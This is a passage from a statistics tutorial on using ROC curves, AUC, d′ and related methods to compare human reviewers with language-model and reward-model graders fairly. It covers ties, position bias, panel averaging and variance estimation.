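The last two columns show how many images are rated at or above each threshold, taking each rating in turn as the threshold. A threshold of 5 flags 33 of the 51 abnormal images and 2 of the 58 normal ones. Lowering it to 4 adds 11 images of each kind, so the true-positive rate becomes 44/51 and the false-positive rate 13/58. The empirical ROC curve runs in straight lines from the bottom-left corner of the graph, through the four points, to the top-right corner.

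The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can also be found by counting. There are 51 × 58 = 2,958 ways to pair an abnormal image with a normal one. The abnormal image has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310 and a lower one in 161. With half credit for ties, the AUC is (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = .893. Adding up the areas of the trapezoids under the curve's straight lines gives the same number, because a group of tied items produces one sloping line, and the triangle under that line is half of the rectangle that the tied pairs would fill. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on models of where species live, traces this equivalence to work in the 1970s and 1980s.

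We can draw an ROC curve from a model's continuous scores without grouping them into categories. We sort the items from most to least suspicious and start at the bottom-left corner. Each flawed item moves the curve up one step and each sound item moves it right one step, but flawed and sound items with the same score make a single diagonal move together. Suppose a model gives scores of .9, .8 and .6 to three flawed items, and .6, .3 and .1 to three sound ones. The curve goes up twice, then diagonally, then right twice. The flawed item has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 8.5/9 = .944.

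### What a coarse scale costs

Most software joins a yes-or-no grader's single point to the two corners of the graph and reports the area underneath. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives what this area amounts to. A flawed item outscores a sound one only when the grader flags the first and not the second, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two items tie when the grader flags both or neither. Adding half the probability of a tie gives

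area = TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½[TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2

This equals balanced accuracy, so it depends on the threshold. It is .773 for H and .681 for A, although both have a true AUC of .856. A's value falls further below the true AUC because A flags so few items, which leaves 59% of its pairs tied, compared with 35% for H.

Software packages can report different areas under the ROC curve for the same data because they treat ties differently. In Muschelli's example, the common packages for R, Python and SAS, which all give half credit for ties, reported an area of .604 for a yes-or-no predictor. One Stata command gave the same result, but another gave no credit for ties and reported .364.

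Using more categories reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If H sorted items into five categories, with boundaries at evidence values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the empirical area would be .839, compared with .856 for A's continuous scores. The model would appear to lead by .017 only because it uses a finer scale.

A team can deal with this in several ways. Comparing the graders at the human's own point needs the fewest assumptions. H has a false-positive rate of .227, and at that rate A's curve has the same true-positive rate as H, .773. Muschelli recommends a similar comparison, with the continuous score at its best threshold. The result covers only one point on the curve, though, and how to choose that point is a separate question.

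Fitting a smooth curve uses the normal model to estimate what lies between the points. For H's yes-or-no flags, the equal-variance formulas recover the AUC of .856 from a single point, but a single point cannot show whether the variances are equal. Ratings are a better basis, and a curve fitted to the four CT points, with unequal variances allowed, has an area of about .91, compared with .893 using straight lines. Hanley (1996) reports that two earlier investigations looked for rating data on which the normal model would be seriously misleading and found none. Fitting can still fail, however. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) describes a study of software that helps radiologists find colon polyps, in which standard methods could not fit a curve for half of the readers because those readers made so few false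 positives.

The remaining choice is to coarsen the model's scores to match the human scale. The category boundaries have to match as well as the number of categories, since the yes-or-no flags of H and A both have two categories and their areas still differ by .09. If H puts 8% of the items in the top category, A's highest-scoring 8% should go in its top band, and so on down the scale. Two graders with the same curve will then produce the same points. This step needs no reference labels, so a team can fix the bands before it sees any results. Coarsening is right for testing whether the person or the model reads the evidence better, but wrong for choosing a model that the team will use with its full scores, because the finer scale is then a real advantage.

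### Unequal variances and the z-ROC

The equal-variance assumption behind d′ can fail when some flaws are glaring and others subtle, which gives the evidence for flawed items a larger standard deviation. Call it σ, keep the standard deviation for sound items at 1, and let μ be the distance between the two means. The true-positive rate at threshold k becomes Φ((μ − k)/σ), while the false-positive rate is still Φ(−k). Taking z of both and eliminating k gives

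z(TPR) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FPR)

If the evidence is normally distributed, a plot of z(TPR) against z(FPR), which psychologists call the z-ROC, is a straight line. Its slope, s = 1/σ, is the standard deviation of the evidence for sound items divided by that for flawed items, so a slope below 1 means the evidence varies more for flawed items.

The CT ratings have a z-ROC slope of about .70. Someone who knew only one row of the table, and applied the equal-variance formula to it, would get a d′ of 2.20 at the strictest threshold, 1.85 at the next, and 1.74 at the two most lenient. (The figure of 2.20 rests on two false positives, so part of the difference may be noise.)

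The usual replacement for d′ is d_a, which divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(TPR) − s × z(FPR)]

When s is 1, d_a equals d′. It has the same relationship to the area under the curve, AUC = Φ(d_a/√2). Suppose a third grader has the same AUC as H and A, .856, but a slope of .6. It flags 78% of flawed items and 23% of sound ones at H's threshold of 0.75, and 57% and 4% at A's threshold of 1.75. The d′ formula gives 1.54 at H's threshold and 1.94 at A's, which wrongly suggests that the grader tells flawed items from sound ones better when it is stricter. The d_a formula gives 1.50 at both thresholds.

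Calculating d_a requires s, and estimating s requires at least two points on the curve. This is a strong reason to collect ratings from people even when the final decision is yes or no. Ordinary regression on the z-ROC points estimates s well enough for a look at the data, but published work normally uses maximum likelihood because both coordinates contain sampling error.

Kornbrot points out that the estimated variances also include any variation in the grader's thresholds. If H's threshold varied from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.5, H's apparent d′ would drop from 1.5 to 1.5/√1.25 = 1.34, even though H judged the evidence just as well. A numerical cut-off on a model's scores does not vary, so analysing ratings can put human graders at a disadvantage. Asking graders to choose between two items would remove that disadvantage.

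### Temperature and the ROC curves of three small models

Cacioli's temperature study, in which both the threshold and the AUC moved, also tested whether the variances were equal. It used two models trained to follow instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and one without that training, Llama-3-8B-Base. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from a second set at each temperature, from 0.1 to 2.0. Correct answers correspond to flawed items in a grading task, and wrong answers to sound ones. Cacioli measured the evidence as the average log probability of the words in the model's answer and split it into 20 bands, which gave each condition's curve up to 19 points.

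In all six combinations of model and question set, the AUC rose by far more than .016, the largest change that Cacioli had decided in advance to count as no change. For the base model on trivia, c rose from −2.51 to −1.43 between the lowest and highest temperatures, and the AUC rose from .751 to .857. Over the same range, the share of questions that it answered correctly fell from 59% to 34%. The model had not learned anything from the more random sampling. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUC to higher temperatures spreading out the probabilities of the answers. Random sampling probably also raises the AUC by adding wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability, which makes them easy to tell from right ones.

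The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. At a temperature of 1, it was between .54 and .63 for the two instruction-tuned models, and .78 and .84 for the base model, close to the .80 typical of human recognition memory. Cacioli suggests that the models' correct answers range from well learned to barely learned, while their wrong answers cluster in between. A slope near .6 is too far from 1 for the simple d′ formula to be used with the instruction-tuned models.

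The study's values of d_a need care. Its printed formula multiplies z(TPR) by s instead of z(FPR). That would be correct if s were the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise, but the paper defines s as the reciprocal. With that definition, the printed formula would give the third grader in the example above a d_a of 1.48 at one threshold and 2.26 at the other. The reported values of d_a also fit badly with the measured areas. Under the normal model, the d_a of 1.97 that Cacioli reports for Mistral implies an AUC of .92, but the measured AUC was .713. Even the lower values of d_a from bands of equal size imply an AUC of at least .84. The areas are the safer results because they do not depend on the formula or the normal model, and they barely changed when Cacioli redrew the bands.

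The models judged only their own answers, through a probability that mixes truth with fluency, so these results are not evidence about grading as such. When Cacioli had them assign probabilities to correct answers worded by someone else, those answers scored no higher than the models' own mistakes in most conditions, although they scored far above wrong answers picked at random. Grading also differs because the judge reads a fixed item, which temperature cannot change. A system prompt that told the instruction-tuned models to be cautious hardly moved their thresholds, but it made them refuse 8 to 11% of questions and lowered d_a by .11 to .25. Telling a judge to be strict may likewise change more than its threshold, and checking for this requires a second ROC curve.

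### Curves that cross, and objections to the AUC

H and the third grader have the same AUC, but their curves cross at a false-positive rate of about .26. The third grader is better below that rate, and H is better above it. At a false-positive rate of .04, the third grader catches 57% of flawed items, compared with 40% on H's curve. At a rate of .5, H catches 93% and the third grader 89%. Neither is better overall, and a team can't choose between them using a single number such as AUC.

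If the team knows roughly how many false positives it can tolerate, it can use the partial area, which is the area under one stretch of the curve. Dividing this area by the width of the stretch gives an average true-positive rate. Over false-positive rates from 0 to .1, the average is .57 for the third grader and .41 for H, a large gap even though their AUCs are identical. The team has to choose the range based on the planned use, before anyone sees the curves, because when curves cross, some ranges can favor one grader and some the other. A partial area also depends on fewer items. With 50 sound items, the stretch from 0 to .1 depends on the five that the grader found most suspicious.

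Halligan and colleagues object to the AUC more broadly. It averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use, and ignores how serious each kind of error is. They cite a survey in which patients and professionals would accept 2,250 false positives to find one more colorectal cancer. The AUC cannot reflect such a preference, so they prefer net benefit, which weights the two kinds of error by their seriousness and by prevalence. Defenders of the AUC reply that seriousness and prevalence matter when choosing a threshold, which should come after measuring how well a test separates the two groups. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Halligan and colleagues themselves consider the AUC most useful early in the assessment of a test. It is therefore more useful to a team still deciding which grader to develop than to one about to deploy a grader at a known threshold.

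Another of their objections concerns missing data. In the polyp study, the median reader working without the software gave false-positive scores to only 2 of the 107 patients. All the observed points were therefore at the far left of the graph, and most of the area lay under a part of the curve that was extrapolated. This is a good argument against quoting a fitted area without showing the points. It is weaker against the empirical area, which doesn't use a fitted curve. Halligan and colleagues add that only 15 to 47% of the patients contributed to the curve, because the rest had the lowest possible score. Those patients do count in the empirical area, because a missed polyp with a score of zero ties with every healthy patient who scored zero, and earns half credit instead of full credit.

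They also doubt that confidence ratings mean anything consistent. Radiologists in one study gave ten different interpretations of "high confidence", including that the finding was obvious and that the image quality was good. Differences in how readers interpret the scale don't distort the AUC, because it uses only the order of each reader's own ratings. If one reader uses the scale inconsistently, that reader's AUC falls, as it should, because the ratings carry less information. The objection is valid when readers rate something other than suspicion. In the polyp study, bigger polyps drew higher ratings, so the scale partly recorded size. Rewording the question is the way to fix this. Kornbrot compared measures of discrimination and bias using confidence ratings from four people who judged the lengths of lines, and found that the area-based measures were the most consistent.

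### Pairwise choices and reward models

Reward models need separate treatment, because their scores may not be comparable from one prompt to the next. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that response a beats response b:

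P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

Training fits the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The likelihood is a product of terms of this form, each of which depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant c to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the likelihood, because [r(a) + c] − [r(b) + c] = r(a) − r(b), and c can be different for each prompt. The preferences therefore don't determine the overall level of scores on a prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt may be better than one that scores 4 on another, so a single ROC curve over all prompts would depend on these arbitrary levels as well as on how well the model tells better responses from worse ones.

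The fair comparison is to give people the same pairs and count how often each grader prefers the better response. Half credit for ties makes this proportion an AUC within prompts. The formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2), turned around, converts it to the familiar scale:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

A reward model that is right on 80% of pairs has a d′ of 1.19, and reviewers who are right on 85.6% have a d′ of 1.5. Neither figure can be fairly compared with a d′ from yes-or-no flags on a mixture of prompts, because anything that makes all the responses to a prompt look suspicious cancels out within a pair but adds noise to the flags.

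Pairwise choice can also recover information that a language model's numerical scores lose. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of comparable responses to the same prompt tied. Landesberg also asked GPT-5 directly which response was better in 7,000 pairs. These comparisons produced ties on 4% of the pairs, while its separate scores tied on 60% of them. With half credit for ties, agreement with the benchmark's reference scores rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from 0.38 to 1.22. Where the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently distinguish between responses that it had scored the same. However, 500 of the 7,000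 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates the overall figures, and the gain was less reliable when the task was to pick the best of four. Still, a researcher who compares human choices with a model's separate scores could easily mistake a coarse scale for poor judgment.

### Response bias in pairwise choice

The formula for d′ assumes an unbiased chooser, but a grader may lean towards one position. Suppose the task is to pick the flawed item, and the grader in effect adds a bonus b to the evidence for whichever item comes first. It picks correctly with probability p₁ = Φ((d′ + b)/√2) when the flawed item is first and p₂ = Φ((d′ − b)/√2) when it is second. Both unknowns can be recovered:

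d′ = [z(p₁) + z(p₂)]/√2

b = [z(p₁) − z(p₂)]/√2

If d′ and b are both 1.5, the grader is right on 98% of pairs with the flawed item first and on 50% with it second. The average is 74%, from which the unbiased formula gives a d′ of 0.92. The two-order formula returns the true value of 1.5. A reward model that scores each response separately has no order bias, so the unbiased formula would give it an unfair advantage over people and language models that see both responses together.

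If this grader saw every pair in both orders, with its evidence unchanged, it would choose the same position both times on 48% of pairs, reversing its verdict. Real judges reach that level. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on pairs of summaries of 200 news articles, with nearly equal lengths and no option to tie. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary by 3.6 to 1 when the article came after the summaries, and the first by 52 to 1 when the article came before them. A correction for position bias therefore has to be estimated using the same prompt layout as the judgments it corrects.

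The bias also differs between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on only 17 of 29, which could be due to chance. Across the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, 15.0% of comparisons favored whichever answer came first in both orders, and 4.2% favored whichever came second. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that one Gemma model followed the first position in about 88% of its choices.

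Many teams discard reversals. The biased grader in the example would then be right on 97% of the remaining pairs, because only the easy ones are left. *Who Judges Matters* warns that discarding pairs also changes the mix of judges, since some keep many more pairs than others. Keeping every pair and averaging the two z values avoids both problems.

Any preference between two identical answers is false, so asking a grader to compare them can reveal bias. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) gave three open models 120 such comparisons each and allowed them to declare a tie. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in two thirds of its comparisons, but only when both answers were empty or contained only spaces. All three models declared a tie in each of the 40 comparisons between two copies of a real answer. Later runs with 102 duplicated answers found no false preferences in most configurations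 and two for gpt-oss-120b.

A judge that passes this test may still be biased, perhaps because exact copies are easy to spot. Usami and colleagues also built 60 pairs of answers that covered the same required points in different words. Llama-3.1-8B, which had tied on every real duplicate, chose the same position in both orders for 58 of these pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 32 pairs and preferred the same answer in both orders for another 27, which suggests that it favors certain wording. Qwen2.5-32B chose the same position in both orders for 5 pairs and tied in both orders for 34.

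When graders can declare a tie, they again need a threshold for how large a difference must be before they name a winner. Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to tie whenever answers differed only in wording or style. The share of comparisons between equal answers in which it named a winner fell from 26% to zero. But when one answer covered one more required point, the share in which it chose that answer also fell, from 94% to 50%. Under both instructions, it called the rest ties and never chose the worse answer. If ties earned half credit, its accuracy would fall from 97% to 75%, and its d′ from 2.7 to 1.0. To compare discrimination, people and models should therefore both have to choose a winner, with the answers shown in both orders, or at least follow the same rule for ties.

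## Summarising a panel of graders without distorting it

A team with several human reviewers often wants one figure to compare the group with a model's ROC curve. The usual method is to average the reviewers' true-positive and false-positive rates separately and plot the two averages as a point. If the reviewers have different thresholds, this point can make the group look worse at telling flawed items from sound ones than any of its members is.

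### Averaged operating points

Suppose H has two colleagues with the same d′ of 1.5. The first flags readily, and the second is as reluctant as A.

| Reviewer | Threshold | FPR | TPR | d′ from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | −0.25 | .599 | .960 | 1.5 |
| H | 0.75 | .227 | .773 | 1.5 |
| Second colleague | 1.75 | .040 | .401 | 1.5 |
| Average of the rates | – | .288 | .712 | 1.12 |

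At a false-positive rate of .288, the curve that all three reviewers share has a true-positive rate of .827, well above the panel's average of .712. A model with a d′ of 1.3 discriminates less well than any of the three, but its curve reaches .771 at that rate, so it passes above the panel's point. Anyone who saw only the graph would conclude that the model beats the average reviewer.

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to Jensen's inequality. Write α for a reviewer's false-positive rate and f(α) for the true-positive rate that the shared curve gives at that point. If f is concave, meaning that the curve bends downwards, and the J reviewers sit at different points on it, then

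(1/J) Σ f(α_j) < f((1/J) Σ α_j)

The left side is the panel's average true-positive rate, and the right side is the height of the curve at the panel's average false-positive rate. The best possible ROC curve for any body of evidence is concave because, as the threshold falls, the grader first flags the items most likely to be flawed, and a smaller share of the items added at each further step is flawed.

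Adding reviewers doesn't fix the shortfall, because it is a bias rather than random noise. Its size depends on how far apart the thresholds are. If the two colleagues had thresholds of 0.25 and 1.25, the averaged point would give a d′ of 1.38.

The averaged point accurately describes how the group performs if the team sends each item to a randomly chosen reviewer. The group will then catch 71% of flawed items and wrongly flag 29% of sound ones, and the weaker model would catch more at the same false-positive rate. But the reviewers do worse only because they disagree about how much evidence to require. If they agreed on one threshold, they would catch 83% of flawed items without wrongly flagging more sound ones.

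### One person with several thresholds

Pooling can also lower the d′ calculated for a single person. Suppose H uses a threshold of −0.25 for answers about medicine and 1.75 for answers about cooking, and each topic makes up half the items and has the same share of flaws. H's overall false-alarm and hit rates are then .319 and .681, which give a d′ of 0.94, although H's d′ is 1.5 within each topic.

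Feng and colleagues argue that incentives can put a doctor below a model's curve, or even below the diagonal that represents guessing, when the doctor has no less information than the model. For example, a doctor anxious not to discourage healthy older couples from having children may require more evidence of risk for them than for younger couples, even though risk rises with age. A point below the curve therefore doesn't by itself show that the person reads the evidence less well.

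Pre-pregnancy checkups in China's Henan Province illustrate this. There, 1,526 doctors assessed 192,551 couples, 2.2% of whom later had an adverse outcome. A neural network trained on 282 facts about each couple predicted these outcomes with an AUC of .677, and the point for the doctors' combined decisions lay well below its ROC curve. The doctors called 20.2% of couples high-risk and classified 78.6% of all couples correctly. These figures imply that they flagged about 22% of the couples who had an adverse outcome and 20% of the others, which is barely better than chance.

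Differences between the doctors' thresholds can't explain such a large gap. If thresholds are normally distributed across doctors with a standard deviation of s, combining the doctors' rates divides d′ by √(1 + s²), as threshold drift does for a single grader. The network's AUC corresponds to a d′ of 0.65, and the doctors' combined rates to about 0.1 at most. Reducing d′ that much would require an s above 5, and most doctors would then flag nearly everyone or nearly no one. The remaining explanations are that the doctors' thresholds vary with the couple or that their judgment is weaker than the network's.

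Feng and colleagues ran one direct test of the effect of thresholds that vary with the couple. They removed the doctors who had fallen below the network's curve and split the remaining cases by whether the couple had a bad outcome in an earlier pregnancy. Within each group, the doctors were on the network's curve or slightly above it, but on the combined data they fell below it. This shows that the reversal can occur in real data, but it is weak evidence about why the doctors as a whole did badly, because the test kept only doctors who had already done well. The smaller group also had only 490 couples, or about 11 adverse outcomes at the study's overall rate. Still, comparing graders within groups of similar items is a sound method, and a team can apply it to any feature that might influence its reviewers' thresholds.

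### Better averages, and summary ROC curves

If each reviewer supplies only yes-or-no flags, the simplest fix is to average the z values instead of the rates. The three reviewers' z(FPR) values are 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75, which average −0.75, and their z(TPR) values average 0.75. Converting back gives an FPR of .227 and a TPR of .773, which lie on the shared curve and give the right d′. This works if the reviewers' z-ROC lines have the same slope, though rates of exactly 0 or 1 again need adjusting first.

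If the reviewers give ratings, the team can draw an ROC curve for each reviewer and average the curves' heights at each false-positive rate. The area under the average curve equals the average of the individual AUCs, .856 in the example, and differences in the reviewers' thresholds don't affect it. When reviewers differ in discrimination, the average curve may not describe any of them, so the graph should show the individual curves too.

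In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) had scores from 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms. Instead of averaging, they used the radiologist with the sixth-highest AUC, .934, to represent the group. The resulting curve is a real person's, but this method discards most of the data, and a radiologist's rank depends partly on luck.

A more common remedy comes from medical meta-analysis, which has long combined results from hospitals that ran tests at different thresholds. The researcher fits a curve through the points, called a summary ROC curve, instead of averaging them. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, proposed treating each human reader as one study in such an analysis. They cited a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI reported simple averages of sensitivity or specificity,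 or of measures derived from them. They also reanalysed several well-known comparisons from the late 2010s. The AI systems are long out of date, but the results show how much the choice of summary method can matter. The table gives 95% intervals where they are available.

| Task | Readers | Area under the readers' summary curve | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | .97 (.96 to .98) | .94 |
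| Any abnormality on knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopedic surgeons | .953 (.937 to .969) | .937 (.895 to .980) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | .73 (.66 to .83) | .77 |

In the skin cancer study, the dermatologists' averaged point was inside the model's curve, which suggested that the model was better. By the summary curve, the dermatologists did better. According to Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, only 4 of the 22 dermatologists were worse than the averaged point.

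Averaging made little difference in the pneumonia study, where the averaged point was close to the summary curve. The problem there was the uncertainty from having only four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia. The original paper reported that the model's F1 was significantly better than the radiologists' average, but the radiologists' interval easily includes the model's AUC.

These reanalyses can also introduce errors. Apart from one study of 301 readers whose researchers supplied the raw data, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated most of the readers' rates by eye from published graphs. They also assumed a curve of the form TPR = FPR^θ, with an area of 1/(1 + θ), which may not match the true curve. If we fit that curve to each of the three reviewers separately, the areas are .93 for the first colleague, .85 for H and .78 for the second colleague, although all three have a true AUC of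 .856. The errors largely cancel when reviewers are spread along the curve, but not when they cluster at one end. A difference of .03 between dermatologists and a model is small compared with errors of this size.

A summary curve also assumes that readers differ mainly in threshold. *Meta-analysis of quantitative diffusion-weighted MR imaging* recommends combining results only within similar subsets when they vary for other reasons. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer did this in the study of 301 readers by fitting a separate curve for each level of experience, which ranged from less than a year to more than ten. Finally, meta-analysis normally combines studies of different patients. If 22 readers judge the same images and the images happen to be easy, all 22 will do well, but the analysis will count them as 22 independent successes and produce too narrow an interval.

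### Pooling raw scores

Teams can also distort a comparison by putting all the graders' scores into one file and calculating a single AUC. Suppose two graders each have a d′ of 1.5, but one gives every item a score 1.5 points higher than the other would. If each grades the same number of flawed and sound items, a random flawed item and a random sound one come from the same grader half the time. A quarter of the time the flawed item comes from the grader with higher scores, which doubles its average lead to 3, and a quarter of the time it comes from the other grader, which cancels the lead. The pooled AUC is therefore

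½Φ(1.5/√2) + ¼Φ(3/√2) + ¼Φ(0) = .799

compared with .856 for each grader alone.

This error can go in either direction. If the grader with higher scores happened to receive more of the flawed items, the offset itself would separate flawed items from sound ones. The table assumes that the two graders judge the same number of items.

| AUC of each grader | Share flawed, grader with higher scores | Share flawed, other grader | Pooled AUC |
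|---|---|---|---|
| .856 | 50% | 50% | .799 |
| .856 | 80% | 20% | .923 |
| .856 | 20% | 80% | .633 |
| .500 | 80% | 20% | .713 |

In the last row, neither grader can tell a flawed item from a sound one, but the pooled scores appear to separate them fairly well. This can easily happen when, for example, a team sends suspicious items to a senior reviewer who also uses the top of the scale more often.

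Correcting scores by subtracting each grader's average can remove real differences between the items they judged. Suppose two graders use the same scale and have a d′ of 1.5, but 80% of one grader's items are flawed and only 20% of the other's are. The first grader's average should be higher because more of the items are flawed. Removing that difference lowers the pooled AUC from the correct .856 to .737. If the graders judged the same items, their averages can be compared directly. If the items only partly overlap, many-facet Rasch models can estimate each grader's severity.

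Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, describe a remedy that needs reference labels but no overlap. They developed it for medical tests that give higher readings at some hospitals than at others, but a grader can take the place of a hospital. The method converts each flawed item's score to a percentile among the sound items that the same grader scored. A flawed item that outscores 90% of that grader's sound items gets .90, whatever the original scale. The average of these percentiles is the adjusted AUC, the chance that a flawed item outscores a sound one from the same grader. It equals the average of the graders' own AUCs, weighted by how many flawed items each one judged. It would be .856 in the first three rows of the table and .5 in the last.

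The percentiles also give an adjusted curve. Each point shows the share of flawed items caught when each grader's threshold is set separately to give the same false-positive rate. Janes and colleagues prefer to report a point from this curve because graders rarely have to say which of two items is the flawed one in practice. However, if a grader has scored only ten sound items, the percentiles of that grader's flawed items can only be measured in steps of 10 percentage points.

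The same arithmetic applies to reward models, whose scores can have an arbitrary offset on every prompt because their training only compares responses to the same prompt. If these offsets vary normally across many prompts, with a standard deviation τ times that of the scores within a prompt, the pooled AUC is about

Φ(d′/√(2 + 2τ²))

For a reward model with a d′ of 1.5 and an AUC of .856 within prompts, this comes to .773 when τ is 1 and .682 when τ is 2.

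Differences in difficulty between prompts can also inflate a pooled AUC. Suppose a reward model scores all responses 1.5 lower on hard prompts, where 80% of responses are flawed, than on easy ones, where 20% are. Its pooled AUC would be .713 even if its scores could not separate flawed from sound responses to the same prompt. A team could use these scores to find prompts that need attention, but not to choose which response to show a user. The team should calculate the AUC within each prompt and then average, unless it will use the scores to compare responses to different prompts.

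### Allowing for chance in both items and graders

Even with a fair summary, the team still has to ask whether the difference between people and model would hold for new items and new reviewers. Many analyses account for only one of these. A t-test on the reviewers' individual AUCs accounts for variation between reviewers but treats the items as fixed. Resampling only the items does the reverse.

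The test items are nearly always a sample, because the grader is meant to be used on new items. Whether the reviewers are a sample depends on the question. A company deciding whether a model grades better than its own three reviewers can treat them as fixed. To claim that the model grades better than reviewers of that kind, the company has to account for the possibility that three others might have done better or worse.

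The standard method for doing both comes from radiology and is named after Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette. In the chapter *Standalone CAD*, Dev Chakraborty adapts it to the comparison of one algorithm with a panel. The first step is to subtract the algorithm's AUC from each reader's AUC on the same items. Reader j's lead over the algorithm is then

D_j = Δ + R_j + ε_j

where Δ is the average lead in the population of readers, R_j is how far this reader differs from that average, and ε_j is the error from having only this sample of items. The errors of different readers are correlated because they judged the same items, and also because every lead subtracts the same algorithm's AUC. If the items happen to suit the algorithm, all the leads shrink together. The squared standard error of the average lead is therefore

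S²/J + C

where S² is the variance of the observed leads, J is the number of readers, and C is the covariance between two readers' errors. To estimate C, the researcher removes one item at a time, recalculates all the leads, and measures how much they move together.

Chakraborty applied this to mammogram ratings from nine radiologists and a computer-aided detection (CAD) program. The radiologists' average AUC was .849 and the program's was .817, a lead of .032. S² was .00088 and C was .00092. A t-test on the nine leads leaves out C, giving a standard error of .010 and a p-value of .012. Including C raises the standard error to .032, as large as the lead, and the p-value to .32.

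About 90% of the squared standard error came from C, which adding radiologists can't reduce. By the same formula, three radiologists would have given a standard error of .035, hardly worse than with nine, while doubling the number of mammograms would have cut it to about .023. The money would have been better spent on more mammograms than on more radiologists, though extra radiologists would have helped more if the panel's members had differed more in ability.

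The result also depends on the measure. The radiologists and the program had marked where they thought the cancer was. When a detection counted only if the location was right, the radiologists scored higher, .783 to .675 (p = .041). The full method works with any measure of this kind, so the team should choose its measure before it sees the results.

Software that implements the method may need checking. In a companion chapter, *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Chakraborty recalls testing the original version on 2,000 simulated datasets with no real difference. A correct test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 100 of them, but the original version found none. Stephen Hillis later fixed this by correcting the degrees of freedom.

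A team that doesn't want to use specialist software can get an approximate interval from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data it already has. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw as many reviewers as there are on the panel, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw flawed items and sound items in the same way, keeping all the scores for an item together.
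3. Calculate the average AUC of the drawn reviewers on the drawn items, and subtract the model's AUC on those same items.

After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If several items are responses to the same prompt, the team should draw prompts instead of single responses, since whatever makes a prompt easy or hard is likely to affect all its responses. Janes and colleagues do the same with hearing tests on newborns, drawing children rather than ears.

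The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of reviewers. With only three, one round in nine draws the same person three times, and on average the procedure understates the variance between reviewers by a third. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* used this kind of layered bootstrap to estimate an average curve for radiologists, in a study planned for 20 readers with 2,000 cases each.

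It is also hard to say what population a panel of different language models represents. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026) argues that researchers should not normally pool AUCs across models that differ in training data and design, because there is no single true AUC for the pooled figure to estimate. The argument concerns reviews that combine models tested on different datasets, and giving every model the same items removes part of the problem. But the average of five models a team happened to choose still doesn't predict how a sixth will do. It is more useful to report each model separately and treat only the items as a sample.

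### Combining human confidence with model probabilities

So far we have described a typical member of the panel. A team may instead want the panel's best joint verdict, which in effect creates a new grader. If two graders with a d′ of 1.5 make independent errors, the average of their evidence has a d′ of 1.5 × √2 = 2.12 and an AUC of .933. If their errors have a correlation of .5, d′ rises only to 1.73. A constant offset between their scales doesn't change these results, because it adds the same amount to every item's average.

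Averaging is a poor way to combine a person's verdict with a model's probability. Suppose A gives an item a calibrated probability of .82 of being flawed, in a set where half the items are, and H calls it sound. Counting H's verdict as 0 and averaging gives .41, so the item would pass. But H passes 22.7% of flawed items and 77.3% of sound ones, so a verdict of "sound" from H multiplies the odds of a flaw by .227/.773 = .29. If the two graders' errors are independent, the odds fall from 4.5 to about 1.3, which is a probability of .57, so the item is still more likely flawed than not.

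Confidence ratings need the same treatment, because the steps between them are rarely equal. In Hanley and McNeil's CT ratings, "definitely abnormal" was about 19 times as common among abnormal images as among normal ones. "Probably abnormal" was only 1.1 times as common, so this rating carried almost no information. Numbering the categories from 1 to 5 and averaging them with a model's output would hide this.

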